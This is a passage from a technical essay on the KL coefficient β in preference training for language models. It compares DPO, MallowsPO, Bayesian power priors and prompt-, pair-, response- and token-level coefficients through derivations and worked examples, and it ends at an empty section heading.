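The last step holds because expanding the square gives −2μ(y)μ₀(y) plus terms whose sums are the same for every ranking. Comparing this with Mallows' formula gives −γ/2 = log φ, so γ = −2 log φ.

Chen and colleagues then use −μ₀(y|x) as the reward in the usual penalised objective, with one β for all prompts. DPO's substitution turns the difference in rank into βΔ, and the loss becomes

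$$-\log\sigma\big(-2\log\phi(x)\cdot\beta\Delta\big)$$

The factor equals 1, which gives ordinary DPO, when φ is about 0.61. It rises to 4.6 at φ = 0.1 and falls to 0.21 at φ = 0.9.

This derivation keeps the KL coefficient and trust in the reference model fixed across prompts and attributes all the variation to the annotators. It can separate trust from annotator variation because it measures reward in ranks, so neighbouring responses differ by exactly 1 on every prompt. This assumption about the reward scale is questionable, since it makes the gap between the best and second-best answers as large for favourite cities as for arithmetic. Without it, the variation could also reflect different levels of trust in the reference model. Chen and colleagues prove both versions, showing that their loss is the same as DPO with either the reward divided by −2 log φ(x) or the KL penalty multiplied by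 the same quantity.

The way they estimate φ blurs the distinction further. They didn't ask several annotators to rank responses to the same prompt. They took the average entropy of a model's next-token distribution along the two responses, written H̄(x), and compared it with its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size k:

$$-2\log\phi(x)\;\approx\;-\phi^*\,\log\frac{\bar H(x)}{\log k}$$

The constant φ* makes the estimate average 1 over the dataset, so it needs no tuning. In Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant, the question of which city the Summer Palace is in gets a high value, and advice on becoming a world-famous writer gets a low one. The entropy comes from either the pretrained model or the fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuned model is also the reference. The coefficient is therefore high where the reference is confident, which is also what a developer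 would choose if they wanted to defer to the reference in those cases. In a simulation, the estimate tracked the true dispersion, but the entropy there came from the simulated preferences, so the result doesn't show whether a language model's entropy tracks human disagreement.

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of a DPO model. The MallowsPO model won the following share of comparisons, with ties counting as half:

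| Test prompts | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 53.3% | 56.0% |

A second version of the method, which counts reversed pairs instead of squaring differences in rank, won between 53% and 61%. The gain was smaller with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instruction following, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 42.6% to 43.1% at the best setting, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points across ten random seeds. MallowsPO did better in five of six combinations of β and learning rate, but DPO's own score ranged from 27% to 43% across those combinations, so choosing a single β and learning rate mattered far more than varying β by prompt. The estimated factors don't vary much. Nearly all of them lay between 0.8 and 1.2 in a film-review dataset, where MallowsPO and DPO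 performed about equally.

Chen and colleagues also added the factor to SimPO, a preference-training method that uses no reference model, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 50.0% to 51.9%, the largest gain in that set of tests. Trust in a reference model can't explain that gain. It doesn't prove the noise reading either, because the factor also changes the size of each pair's gradient. Chen and colleagues leave open why their method beats DPO and what the dispersion index contributes. Shuffling the factors among prompts would be a simple test of whether it matters which prompt gets which factor.

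### Exponents in Bayesian statistics

Statisticians have long used exponents to decide how much one source of evidence should count. The closest match to varying trust in a prior is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed for clinical trials, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* recounts. A researcher wants to use an earlier trial as prior information for a new one but isn't sure that the patients are comparable. The power prior raises the earlier trial's likelihood to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

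$$\pi(\theta\,|\,D_0,a_0)\;\propto\;L(\theta\,|\,D_0)^{a_0}\,\pi_0(\theta)$$

Here θ is the quantity under study, D₀ is the earlier data and π₀ is the prior before either trial. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, which applies the method to two cancer trials, explains that a₀ = 0 ignores the earlier trial and a₀ = 1 gives the usual Bayesian update. For values in between, according to *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials*, an earlier trial with n₀ patients counts as a₀n₀ patients. With a₀ = 0.25, 200 patients would count as 50.

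The equivalent in preference training would be an exponent on the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,a(x)}\exp(r)$. Setting a below 1 reduces trust in the reference model in a literal sense, and it changes the odds between equally rewarded responses, which a prompt-dependent β does not. The two equally good wordings from the earlier example keep their odds of 4 to 1 whatever β is, but a = 0.1 shrinks them to 1.15 to 1. When a = β, the two approaches rank all responses in the same order but with different confidence, and the power prior gives the same result as Soft Preference Learning with an entropy weight of 1.

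β itself is closer to the weight in general Bayesian updating. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, wanted to update beliefs about a quantity such as a median without modelling the whole distribution of the data. They replaced the likelihood with a loss function l(θ, x), where x now stands for the data, and chose the new distribution ν that minimises

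$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\nu}[\,l(\theta,x)\,]+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi)$$

Minimizing the sum of w times the expected loss and the KL divergence from the prior π(θ) gives a distribution proportional to π(θ)exp(−w·l(θ, x)). When the loss is minus the reward and w = 1/β, minimizing this sum is the objective of preference training. A KL divergence is provably the only penalty for which updating on two observations in turn gives the same answer as updating on both at once.

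That requirement does not determine w. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) points out that a probability density has to integrate to 1 but a loss can have any scale, so someone has to calibrate the loss against the prior. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, including setting w so that, before any data arrive, the expected loss from the data equals the expected loss from the prior. For squared error and data with variance v, this gives w = 1/(2v), the same weight as a normal likelihood. Noisier data then get a smaller w, which corresponds to a higher β.

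Another suggestion is easier to apply to prompts. If the analyst can say how much a given difference in loss should shift the odds between two hypotheses, that determines w. For a prompt, a developer would have to decide, for example, that a reward difference of 2 should multiply the odds between two responses by 10, which gives β = 2/ln 10 = 0.87. The developer can't get this judgement from the preference labels.

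*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) distinguishes a belief posterior, which gives probabilities for an uncertain state of the world, from a decision posterior, which is a randomised rule for choosing actions. An update with a loss function gives a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and terms that depend only on the data. In ordinary Bayesian inference, the probability model sets the weight of the evidence at 1, whereas in a decision posterior the weight is part of the decision-maker's preferences. The yes-or-no variable O from the Bayesian derivation of RLHF supplies a likelihood, but a different one for each β, so a developer can't use it to choose β.

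Weights can also differ between individual observations. Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2016), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*, raise each observation's likelihood to its own power and infer the powers together with everything else. With one choice of prior on the weights (a gamma distribution with parameters a and b), the most probable weight is

$$\hat w_n=\frac{a-1}{b-\log \ell_n}$$

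where ℓₙ is the likelihood of observation n, so observations that fit the rest of the model badly count for less. In a simulation, a network normally had a waiting time of about 5 but failed a quarter of the time, when the waiting time averaged 50. The ordinary posterior was confidently centred on 18, while the reweighted one recovered the normal rate. Applied to preference pairs, this would be doubt about particular labels, with no change in the standing of the prior. The risk is that a correct label which contradicts a widespread error in the data looks just like a mistake.

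### An exponent on the likelihood or a scale inside the sigmoid

A weight of this kind goes in front of the logarithm in the DPO loss, where b(x) goes inside the sigmoid. With both, the loss is −w log σ(bΔ). Suppose that many annotators compare A and B, and 75% prefer A. The average loss on that prompt is

$$-w\,\big[\,0.75\log\sigma(b\Delta)+0.25\log\sigma(-b\Delta)\,\big]$$

This reaches its minimum at bΔ = ln 3, whatever the value of w. Halving w makes the prompt count for less when it competes with other prompts for the same network weights, but doesn't change the margin Δ at which the model fits its labels. Halving b doubles that margin. So if a developer distrusts a prompt's labels and lowers b to discount them, the optimal model moves further from the reference on that prompt.

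The exponent and the scale also differ in what they imply about the annotator. If σ(u) = 0.75, halving the scale gives preference probabilities of 63% and 37%, which describe a less consistent annotator. An exponent of one half gives 0.87 and 0.50, which add up to 1.37, so they can't be the probabilities of the two possible labels. Dividing by the total doesn't fix this, because the total depends on u, and McAlinn and Takanashi show that a loss is a true likelihood only when this total is constant. Weighting the DPO loss is a reasonable way to discount labels, but it doesn't model how noisy annotators behave.

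With normally distributed noise, trusting the reference model more has the same effect as doubting the labels more. Li and Luo (2026) note in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* that raising a Gaussian likelihood to a power α is equivalent to increasing the noise variance from σ² to σ²/α. That may be why people expect "noisier labels" to mean "stay closer to the prior". A noisy thermometer still gives a reading in degrees, and more noise only makes the reading less certain. But a preference rate gives the reward difference in units of the noise, so changing the assumed noise changes the estimate itself.

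The effect of label noise also depends on the number of labels. Suppose that before any labels arrive, the reward difference d has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². After a single label in favour of A, the expected value of d is about c·s²/2 when c·s is small, so noisier labels imply a smaller difference. After thousands of labels that split 75 to 25, the expected value is close to (ln 3)/c, so noisier labels imply a larger difference. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and in that case the intuition about caution is right. But the DPO loss contains no prior over reward differences, and with a single label it pushes Δ upwards without limit. Any caution comes from the network, the other examples and the length of training.

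### Uncertain rewards

Doubt about the labels can soundly justify a higher β through its effect on the average reward. If an estimated reward difference has error variance v, and true differences have mean 0 and variance s², the best guess at the true difference is the estimate multiplied by s²/(s² + v). Using that guess is equivalent to keeping the original estimate and multiplying β by 1 + v/s², which doubles β when the error variance equals the true variance.

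Some uncertainty remains after this correction, and its effect is different. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give each response a distribution of possible rewards. Suppose it is normal with mean μ and variance σ² (a variance here, not the sigmoid). In the Bayesian derivation, the likelihood of a response is exp(r/β), and averaging over the possible rewards gives

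$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]=\exp\Big(\frac{\mu}{\beta}+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}\Big)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}\Big]\Big)$$

Marginalising over the uncertainty gives the response an effective reward of μ + σ²/(2β). Uncertainty therefore makes a response *more* attractive, because the exponential gives more weight to very high possible rewards than to very low ones.

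A developer worried about errors in the reward model wants the opposite. Hahami and colleagues get it by letting an imaginary adversary choose the reward distribution, with a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from the believed distribution. The effective reward becomes μ − σ²/(2β). They use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty for simplicity, but say the two have distinct roles and need not be equal.

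Neither correction is equivalent to changing β. For example, two responses might be equally probable under the reference model, with mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.8 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, marginalising gives effective rewards of 2.25 and 0.85, and the pessimistic version gives −0.25 and 0.75. The pessimistic version reverses their order, which no positive β could do. If every response to a prompt had the same variance, each correction would shift all the rewards equally and leave the policy unchanged. The effect of both corrections therefore depends on which responses are uncertain, and a single β(x) can't express that.

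A third option is to ignore the variance. In their work on Wasserstein robustness, Wang and colleagues prove that only the mean reward matters if a developer must commit to one policy and cares about expected reward. Marginalising gives a different answer because it conditions on success, which is evidence that the response's reward was high.

Their experiments suggest that too much pessimism can hurt performance. Standard robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst plausible reward, reached a peak score of 0.79 on a separate "gold" reward model, while two ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, reached 1.20 and 1.27. The highest score, 1.43, came from a version that minimised regret, the shortfall against the best policy for whichever plausible reward turned out to be true. These methods define the set of plausible rewards differently from Hahami and colleagues, so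 the results don't test the σ²/(2β) formula, but they are evidence against the assumption that more caution about the reward is always safer.

### β as a price

One can also interpret β without reference to belief. McAlinn and Takanashi describe the baseline distribution in a decision posterior as a default rule, and the KL term as the penalty for departing from it. β is then the penalty per nat, in units of reward.

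Suppose a developer has a fixed KL budget shared across all prompts and wants to maximize total reward. At the optimum, the marginal reward per nat of KL must be the same for every prompt, because otherwise the developer could increase total reward by moving some of the budget to prompts with a higher marginal reward. This marginal reward is exactly β(x), so with one budget and one scale of reward, the efficient β is the same for every prompt.

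For example, suppose the rewards for the reference model's responses are normally distributed on two prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 2 on the second. Setting β = 1 on both raises the average reward by 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, with KL divergences of 0.5 and 2 nats. The total gain is 5, and the total KL divergence is 2.5 nats. If the developer instead sets β to 0.5 on the first prompt and 2 on the second, the total KL divergence is still 2.5 nats, but the total gain falls to 4.

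A uniform β lets the model move farther from the reference on some prompts than on others. The model moved four times as far on the prompt where there was more to gain. Because a larger reward difference already produces a bigger change, a prompt's need for a bigger change is no reason to lower β(x). A good reason to vary β(x) has to concern how heavily each nat of divergence should be penalized. A nat might do more harm on some prompts, because the reference is especially reliable there or the reward especially easy to exploit. The reward scale might also differ between prompts, in which case β(x) only converts units. Under the noise reading, MallowsPO is consistent with a penalty per nat that, measured in ranks, is the same on every prompt.

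### Better reward models and lower β

The clearest evidence that the best β depends on more than the reference model comes from an experiment that varied the reward model and kept the reference fixed. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with PPO, using reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. With the smaller reward model, overall performance dropped sharply as β fell. With the larger one, performance held up better, and they used β = 0.0325 instead of 0.05. They relate this to earlier findings that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise. Because the reference was the same in both cases, interpreting β only as trust in the reference can't explain the difference.

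The best β also depended on the test. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 were highest at the lowest β, while scores on grade-school mathematics fell. Ivison and colleagues point out that GPT-4 preferences shaped the reward models and that GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2, so following the reward too closely did little to lower scores on that test.

The identifiability problem complicates this comparison too. Ivison and colleagues didn't normalise the rewards, and they mention that reward models can have very different output ranges, although they found PPO fairly robust to this. If the larger reward model's scores spanned a narrower range, β would have had to be lower just to keep r/β the same. A 35% narrower range would account for the fall in β from 0.05 to 0.0325. Rescaling both reward models to the same spread on a common set of responses, then repeating the search for β, would show how much of the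 difference was due to reward quality.

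## Coefficients that vary by prompt, pair, response or token

In the arguments about trust and label noise, every response to a prompt had the same β. Many methods instead vary β by preference pair, response or token. With these methods there is usually no posterior, because a posterior needs a likelihood for each response that depends only on that response and the evidence about it.

### Prompts

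When β varies only by prompt, the optimal policy is still a posterior. The policy's distribution can be optimized separately for each prompt, so β(x) replaces β in that prompt's posterior. It also replaces β in the DPO loss, because both responses in a pair share the same β(x).

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* treats β as the Lagrange multiplier for a limit on the distance from the reference, and argues that one limit may not suit every example. If a developer sets a separate KL limit for each prompt, β(x) is the value at which the posterior just reaches that limit. For the earlier pair of prompts, whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 2, limits of 0.5 nats each require β = 1 and β = 2, and the total gain in reward is 3. A shared β of 1.58 uses the same total of 1 nat and gains 3.16, so the separate limits gain slightly less reward but guarantee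 that each prompt stays within its own limit.

All this assumes that β(x) doesn't depend on the policy being trained and that the network is flexible enough to reach a separate optimum on every prompt.

### Pairs and the cycle condition

Write s(y) for the log-ratio log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so that the margin Δ between two responses is the difference between their values of s. If the pair (i, j) has its own coefficient β_ij, DPO fits the preferences on that pair exactly when

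$$s(y_i)-s(y_j)=\frac{r(y_i)-r(y_j)}{\beta_{ij}}$$

Suppose response A has a reward 1 higher than B, and B has a reward 1 higher than C. A developer uses β = 0.1 for A–B and B–C, and β = 0.5 for A–C. The policy must then shift A over B by 1/0.1 = 10 nats, B over C by 10 nats, and A over C by 2/0.5 = 4 nats. But the first two shifts add up to a shift of 20 nats for A over C, so no policy can fit all three pairs.

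In general, the required shifts must sum to zero around every closed loop of compared responses:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{r(y_i)-r(y_{i+1})}{\beta_{i,i+1}}=0,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_1$$

The shifts around the loop A–B–C–A sum to 10 + 10 − 4 = 16. When the shifts around every loop sum to zero, we can set s to zero for one response, find its value for the others by adding the shifts along any path, and normalise the result into a policy.

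Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, study the same condition for data such as film ratings. They treat pairwise preferences as flows along the edges of a graph and ask when the flows could come from a single score for each item. If people have compared every pair, checking that the flows sum to zero around each triangle is enough. If some comparisons are missing, an inconsistency can occur in a longer loop without showing up in any triangle. For example, four responses compared in a ring contain no triangle, but the shifts around the ring may not sum to zero.

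The condition holds for all rewards only if every pair in a loop has the same β. Each reward appears in two neighbouring terms of the sum, multiplied by 1/β for one pair and by −1/β for the next, and these cancel for every possible reward only if the two coefficients are equal. Varying coefficients can still satisfy the condition for particular rewards. If the reward differences for A–B and B–C are both 1, with β = 0.1 on A–B and 0.5 on B–C, the shifts are 10 and 2, so A–C needs a shift of 12, which β = 1/6 provides. The resulting policy is the ordinary posterior at β = 1 for a different reward, with scores of 12, 2 and 0. A consistent set of pair coefficients therefore has the same effect as stretching some reward differences more than others.

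When the condition fails, DPO finds a compromise that depends on the dataset. Suppose that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Minimising the average loss then gives these shifts, in nats:

| Pair | β | Required shift | DPO, pairs equally common | DPO, A–B and B–C ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.1 | 10 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| B–C | 0.1 | 10 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| A–C | 0.5 | 4 | 4.8 | 14.3 |

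The pair with the highest β has the most influence on the fit. Near the minimum, a given error in a pair's shift raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to nβ²p(1 − p), where n is the number of comparisons and p is the preference rate. In the example, an error on A–C raises the loss about 13 times as much as the same error on A–B. The fitted model implies that people prefer A to B 56% of the time, compared with 73% in the labels. An unweighted least-squares fit, the kind of compromise that Jiang and colleagues use, would give shifts of 4.7, 4.7 and 9.3. They use the size of the remaining error to measure how far the data are from having any single ranking.

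The last column of the table would be impossible if a posterior existed. When one policy fits every pair, collecting more comparisons of one pair makes the estimate more precise but does not move the optimum.

Most preference datasets avoid the problem because they have one pair per prompt, and a single pair contains no loop. The coefficient can then be written as β(x), but it may still depend on chance. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, describe how a widely used version of the UltraFeedback dataset was built. GPT-4 graded four responses to each prompt. The highest-scoring one became the preferred response, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. Under a rule that sets β from the pair, a different draw could have given the same prompt a different posterior. Using all six pairs among the four responses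 would remove the random draw but create loops.

### Responses

Suppose instead that each response has its own coefficient β(y), which multiplies that response's term in the penalty. For one prompt, the policy maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

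$$r(y)-\beta(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\beta(y)-\lambda=0
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta(y)}-1$$

If β is constant, λ changes every log-probability by the same amount and cancels from the odds between two responses. Otherwise it remains:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-\lambda}{\beta(y_1)}-\frac{r(y_2)-\lambda}{\beta(y_2)}$$

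The value of λ depends on the rewards, coefficients and reference probabilities of all the responses to the prompt. The optimum isn't a posterior, because adding a third response would change the odds between the first two even though the evidence about them stayed the same.

The penalty is also no longer a divergence, because it can be negative. Suppose the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, with β = 1 for A and β = 0.1 for B. Lowering A's probability to 0.4 and raising B's to 0.6 makes the penalty 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 ln 1.2 = −0.078, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. If A and B have equal rewards, the optimum gives A 0.21 and B 0.79, so the higher coefficient, which was meant to keep A's probability near the reference, more than halves it.

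For DPO, solve the same equation for the reward and subtract:

$$r(y_w)-r(y_l)=\beta(y_w)\,s(y_w)-\beta(y_l)\,s(y_l)+\beta(y_w)-\beta(y_l)$$

Here λ does cancel, although it remains in the policy's odds, and a constant β(y_w) − β(y_l) is left over. A developer who simply puts β(y_w)s(y_w) − β(y_l)s(y_l) into the DPO loss drops that constant. The shortened loss still corresponds to a well-defined objective, with the penalty

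$$\sum_y\beta(y)\Big[\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\pi(y)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big]$$

Every term in this sum is at least zero, and all of them are zero only when the policy equals the reference. The optimum becomes log(π/π_ref) = (r − λ)/β(y), so λ is the reward at which a response keeps its reference probability. Responses with rewards above λ become more probable, those with rewards below it become less probable, and a high β(y) makes either change smaller. This is a reasonable way to hold particular responses near their reference probability, but it still doesn't give a posterior, because λ remains in the odds.

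One could also divide each reward by β(y) and leave the KL penalty alone. The optimum is then proportional to π_ref(y)exp(r(y)/β(y)), which has the form of a posterior, but preference data can no longer determine it. DPO's reward difference now contains the term (β(y_w) − β(y_l)) log Z(x), and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The optimum also depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which can't be recovered from comparisons. In the example where β is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, the two responses remain equally likely if both rewards are 0. B becomes about 8,100 times as probable as A if both rewards are 1, and A becomes about 8,100 times as probable as B if both are −1.

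*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes this second route at the level of tokens. It divides each token's reward by a coefficient that depends on which token the response contains, which leaves a sum of normalising terms, δ, inside the sigmoid. The paper proves that dropping δ doesn't change which policy maximises the preference probability, because the sigmoid is increasing and δ doesn't depend on the policy. This is true of a single preference probability, but training averages a loss over many labels, and dropping δ can change which policy minimises that average. If 75% of annotators prefer response A, the loss is lowest when the policy's part of the expression equals ln 3 − δ with δ included, or ln 3 without it.

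Their coefficient also depends on the preference label. A token that an earlier DPO model favoured gets a higher coefficient in a preferred response and a lower one in a rejected response. If a response won one comparison and lost another, the same token in it would need two different coefficients.

### Tokens

Let s now stand for the prompt and the tokens so far, and a for the next token. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, note that the KL divergence for a whole response equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so with a constant β it makes no difference whether the penalty applies to the response or to its tokens. With a coefficient β(s) at each position, the objective is

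$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[r(s_t,a_t)-\beta(s_t)\log\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}\Big]$$

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, solved this problem for decision trees in general. (They give each node an inverse temperature, which is 1/β here.) The solution works backwards from the end of the response. Let V(s) be the highest expected reward, net of penalties, that a policy can obtain from s onwards, with V = 0 once the response is complete. Choosing token a leads to a new position s′ and is worth

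$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s')$$

The choice at s is then the familiar problem with a single β and with Q as the reward, so

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta(s)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a'|s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\beta(s)\big)}$$

Put this policy back into Q(s, a) − β(s) log(π*/π_ref). The Q terms cancel, and every token gives the same number, which must therefore be the value of the position:

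$$V(s)=\beta(s)\,\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta(s)\big)$$

V(s) approaches the Q of the best token as β(s) approaches zero, and the average Q under the reference as β(s) grows. A high coefficient late in a response therefore makes the value of an earlier token roughly what the reference model would achieve by continuing from it. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same two formulas with a constant coefficient, computing them at each step of an imitation-learning algorithm.

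To see whether these token choices add up to a posterior over whole responses, sum the log-ratios along a response:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}=\sum_t\frac{r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)}{\beta(s_t)}$$

When β is constant, the intermediate values V cancel in the sum over tokens, leaving (r(x, y) − V(x))/β. Since V(x) = β log Z(x), this gives the sequence posterior. If β changes between positions t and t + 1, the sum keeps a term V(s_{t+1})(1/β(s_t) − 1/β(s_{t+1})). The value V(s_{t+1}) depends on other ways the response could have continued, so the likelihood of a response no longer depends on its own reward alone, and the token choices generally don't form the sequence posterior.

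In a small example, the reference gives A and B equal probability as the first token. After A, its continuation has reward 1 a tenth of the time and reward 0 otherwise. After B, the reward is always 0.5.

| | β = 0.1 throughout | β = 0.1 for the first token, 1 for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Value after A | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Value after B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Odds at the first token | 15 to 1 for A | 30 to 1 for B |
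| Chance of reward 1 after A | 99.96% | 23% |

With β = 0.1 throughout, the value after A is 0.1 ln(0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9) = 0.77, and the odds of A over B are exp((0.77 − 0.5)/0.1), or about 15. The sequence posterior gives the same odds. Raising only the second token's coefficient to 1 lowers the value after A to ln(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16, because the policy must now stay close to the reference after A, where success is rare. The policy then favors B at the first token, although the coefficient there hasn't changed, and the first token's KL divergence from the reference rises from 0.46 to 0.55 nats. A developer who raised β on the second token because they trusted the reference there would therefore also reverse the policy's preference at the first.

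Sampling also shows the reversal. According to *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), when the temperature changes along a path, a sampler must require a number of successes from the later part that depends on the ratio of the two temperatures. In the example, the sampler draws responses from the reference and keeps each with probability exp((r − 1)/β). At β = 0.1, it keeps B 0.7% of the time. At β = 1, a continuation of A passes 43% of the time, but with coefficients of 1 and 0.1 it has to pass ten times in a row, which happens 0.02% of the time.

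Ortega and Braun also show how to convert a problem with mixed coefficients into one with a single coefficient by changing the rewards. At a uniform β of 0.1, changing the rewards after A from 1 and 0 to 0.24 and 0.14 would produce exactly the policy in the last column of the table. There is always some reward that makes the policy a sequence posterior, but that reward depends on the reference's probabilities, so it no longer represents evidence separate from the prior.

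### Token coefficients in DPO and reinforcement learning

DPO can survive the loss of the sequence posterior. The appendix to *2D-DPO* (2024) shows why. Multiplying each token's log-ratio by its coefficient before adding them up removes the division by β(s_t), and the intermediate values cancel again:

$$\sum_t\beta(s_t)\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}=r(x,y)-V(x)$$

Both responses to a prompt share V(x), so it cancels in the reward difference, and a DPO loss with weighted log-ratios is exact. The derivation lets the coefficient depend on the text before the next token but not on the token itself, because the formula for V(s) uses one coefficient for all possible next tokens. *2D-DPO* and *MuSC* (2025) both conclude that the coefficient may also depend on the next token, but that brings back the leftover terms from the response-level case.

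Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, seem to contradict this result, saying that the normalising terms generally do not cancel even when the coefficients are fixed. They differ because their objective optimises each token for its immediate reward and ignores its effect on later rewards, so there are no future values to cancel the normalising terms. In the A and B example, if all the reward arrives with the second token, their solution leaves the first token at even odds for every β. They describe their loss as an approximation.

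Some recent methods also set coefficients in ways the exact result doesn't cover. Zhao and colleagues take the log-ratio of each token in the response and divide it by an average over the whole response, including later tokens. Huang and colleagues ask a model to compare the two responses and weight each token by the model's attention to it, so a token's coefficient depends on the rival response. They acknowledge that their weighted penalty isn't a proper KL divergence and that finding the exact optimum would require dynamic programming over tokens.

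In its place they prove a bound on the total variation distance between their approximate policy and the true optimum, which shrinks as the weights become more equal. Their own weights are far from equal. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, preferred responses average 357 tokens, and the largest weight in a response averages 0.0915, about 33 times an equal share. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. At that length, this happens only if no token's log-ratio exceeds about 0.00002 nats, so the theorem, though correct, offers no practical assurance here.

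Both methods multiply the log-ratios of important tokens by a larger number, but Zhao and colleagues, who define that number as β/β_t, say it lets those tokens move further from the reference, while Huang and colleagues say it holds them more tightly. Huang and colleagues are right about the optimum, because the multiplier is the coefficient itself in the DPO formula above. But a larger multiplier also enlarges the token's gradient, so important tokens may still move further during a short training run.

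In reinforcement learning, a common way of applying the penalty does not train the model toward the sequence posterior, even when β is constant. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that GRPO implementations usually penalise each token only for its own divergence. But an early token also affects which later positions the model reaches and the penalties it incurs there, so the correct gradient for a token includes the penalties on all the tokens after it. If the coefficient varies, each later log-ratio would be multiplied by its own β(s).

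The A and B example shows the size of the error with raw rewards and without GRPO's rescaling. When β = 0.1 throughout, the trained model obtains a reward of almost 1 after A, but incurs a penalty of 0.23 for the divergence this requires. Penalising each token alone leaves that later penalty out of the choice of first token, so the model favours A by 148 to 1, whereas the posterior favours it by 15 to 1. When the second token's coefficient is raised to 1, the same omission makes the model favour B by 15 to 1 instead of 30 to 1.

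## Whether the coefficient acts as a prior in real training

The posterior describes the model that preference training would produce if it reached its optimum. Real training makes a limited number of updates on a limited set of responses, and β affects both how fast the model moves and where it is heading, two effects that can oppose each other.

### Target and speed

If a fraction p of annotators prefer $y_w$, DPO's target margin, at which the model fits their labels, is

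$$\Delta^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With p = 0.75, the target is 11 nats at β = 0.1 and 2.2 nats at β = 0.5. A higher β puts the target closer to the reference, as a stronger prior should.

The speed depends on the push from each label, β·σ(−βΔ). A higher β makes this push larger at the start, but the push then shrinks faster as the margin Δ grows. At Δ = 0, the push is 0.25 for β = 0.5 and 0.05 for β = 0.1. The two are nearly equal at a margin of 5 nats, and at 10 nats the push is 0.003 for β = 0.5 and 0.027 for β = 0.1.

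To see how this adds up, imagine training on one pair, with each step raising Δ by the size of the gradient. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, the margin after t steps satisfies

$$\beta^2 t=\beta\Delta+e^{\beta\Delta}-1$$

| Steps | Margin at β = 0.5 | Margin at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 190 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 22 |

After 20 steps, the pair with the higher β has moved three times as far from the reference, whereas a stronger prior would have kept it closer. The order reverses only after about 190 steps. For any fixed number of steps, the β that gives the largest margin is the one at which βΔ = 2, an implied preference probability of 88%. A slightly higher β would therefore have moved the model further from the reference on a pair that ends training below 88%, and kept it closer on a pair that ends above 88%.

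In a real run, thousands of pairs share the same network weights, so these step counts don't apply. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients. This rescaling largely cancels the initial factor of β when all examples have the same coefficient, but it can't cancel differences in β between examples in the same batch. The effect of β on training speed therefore matters more for a per-example β than for a single one.

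### One-sided labels

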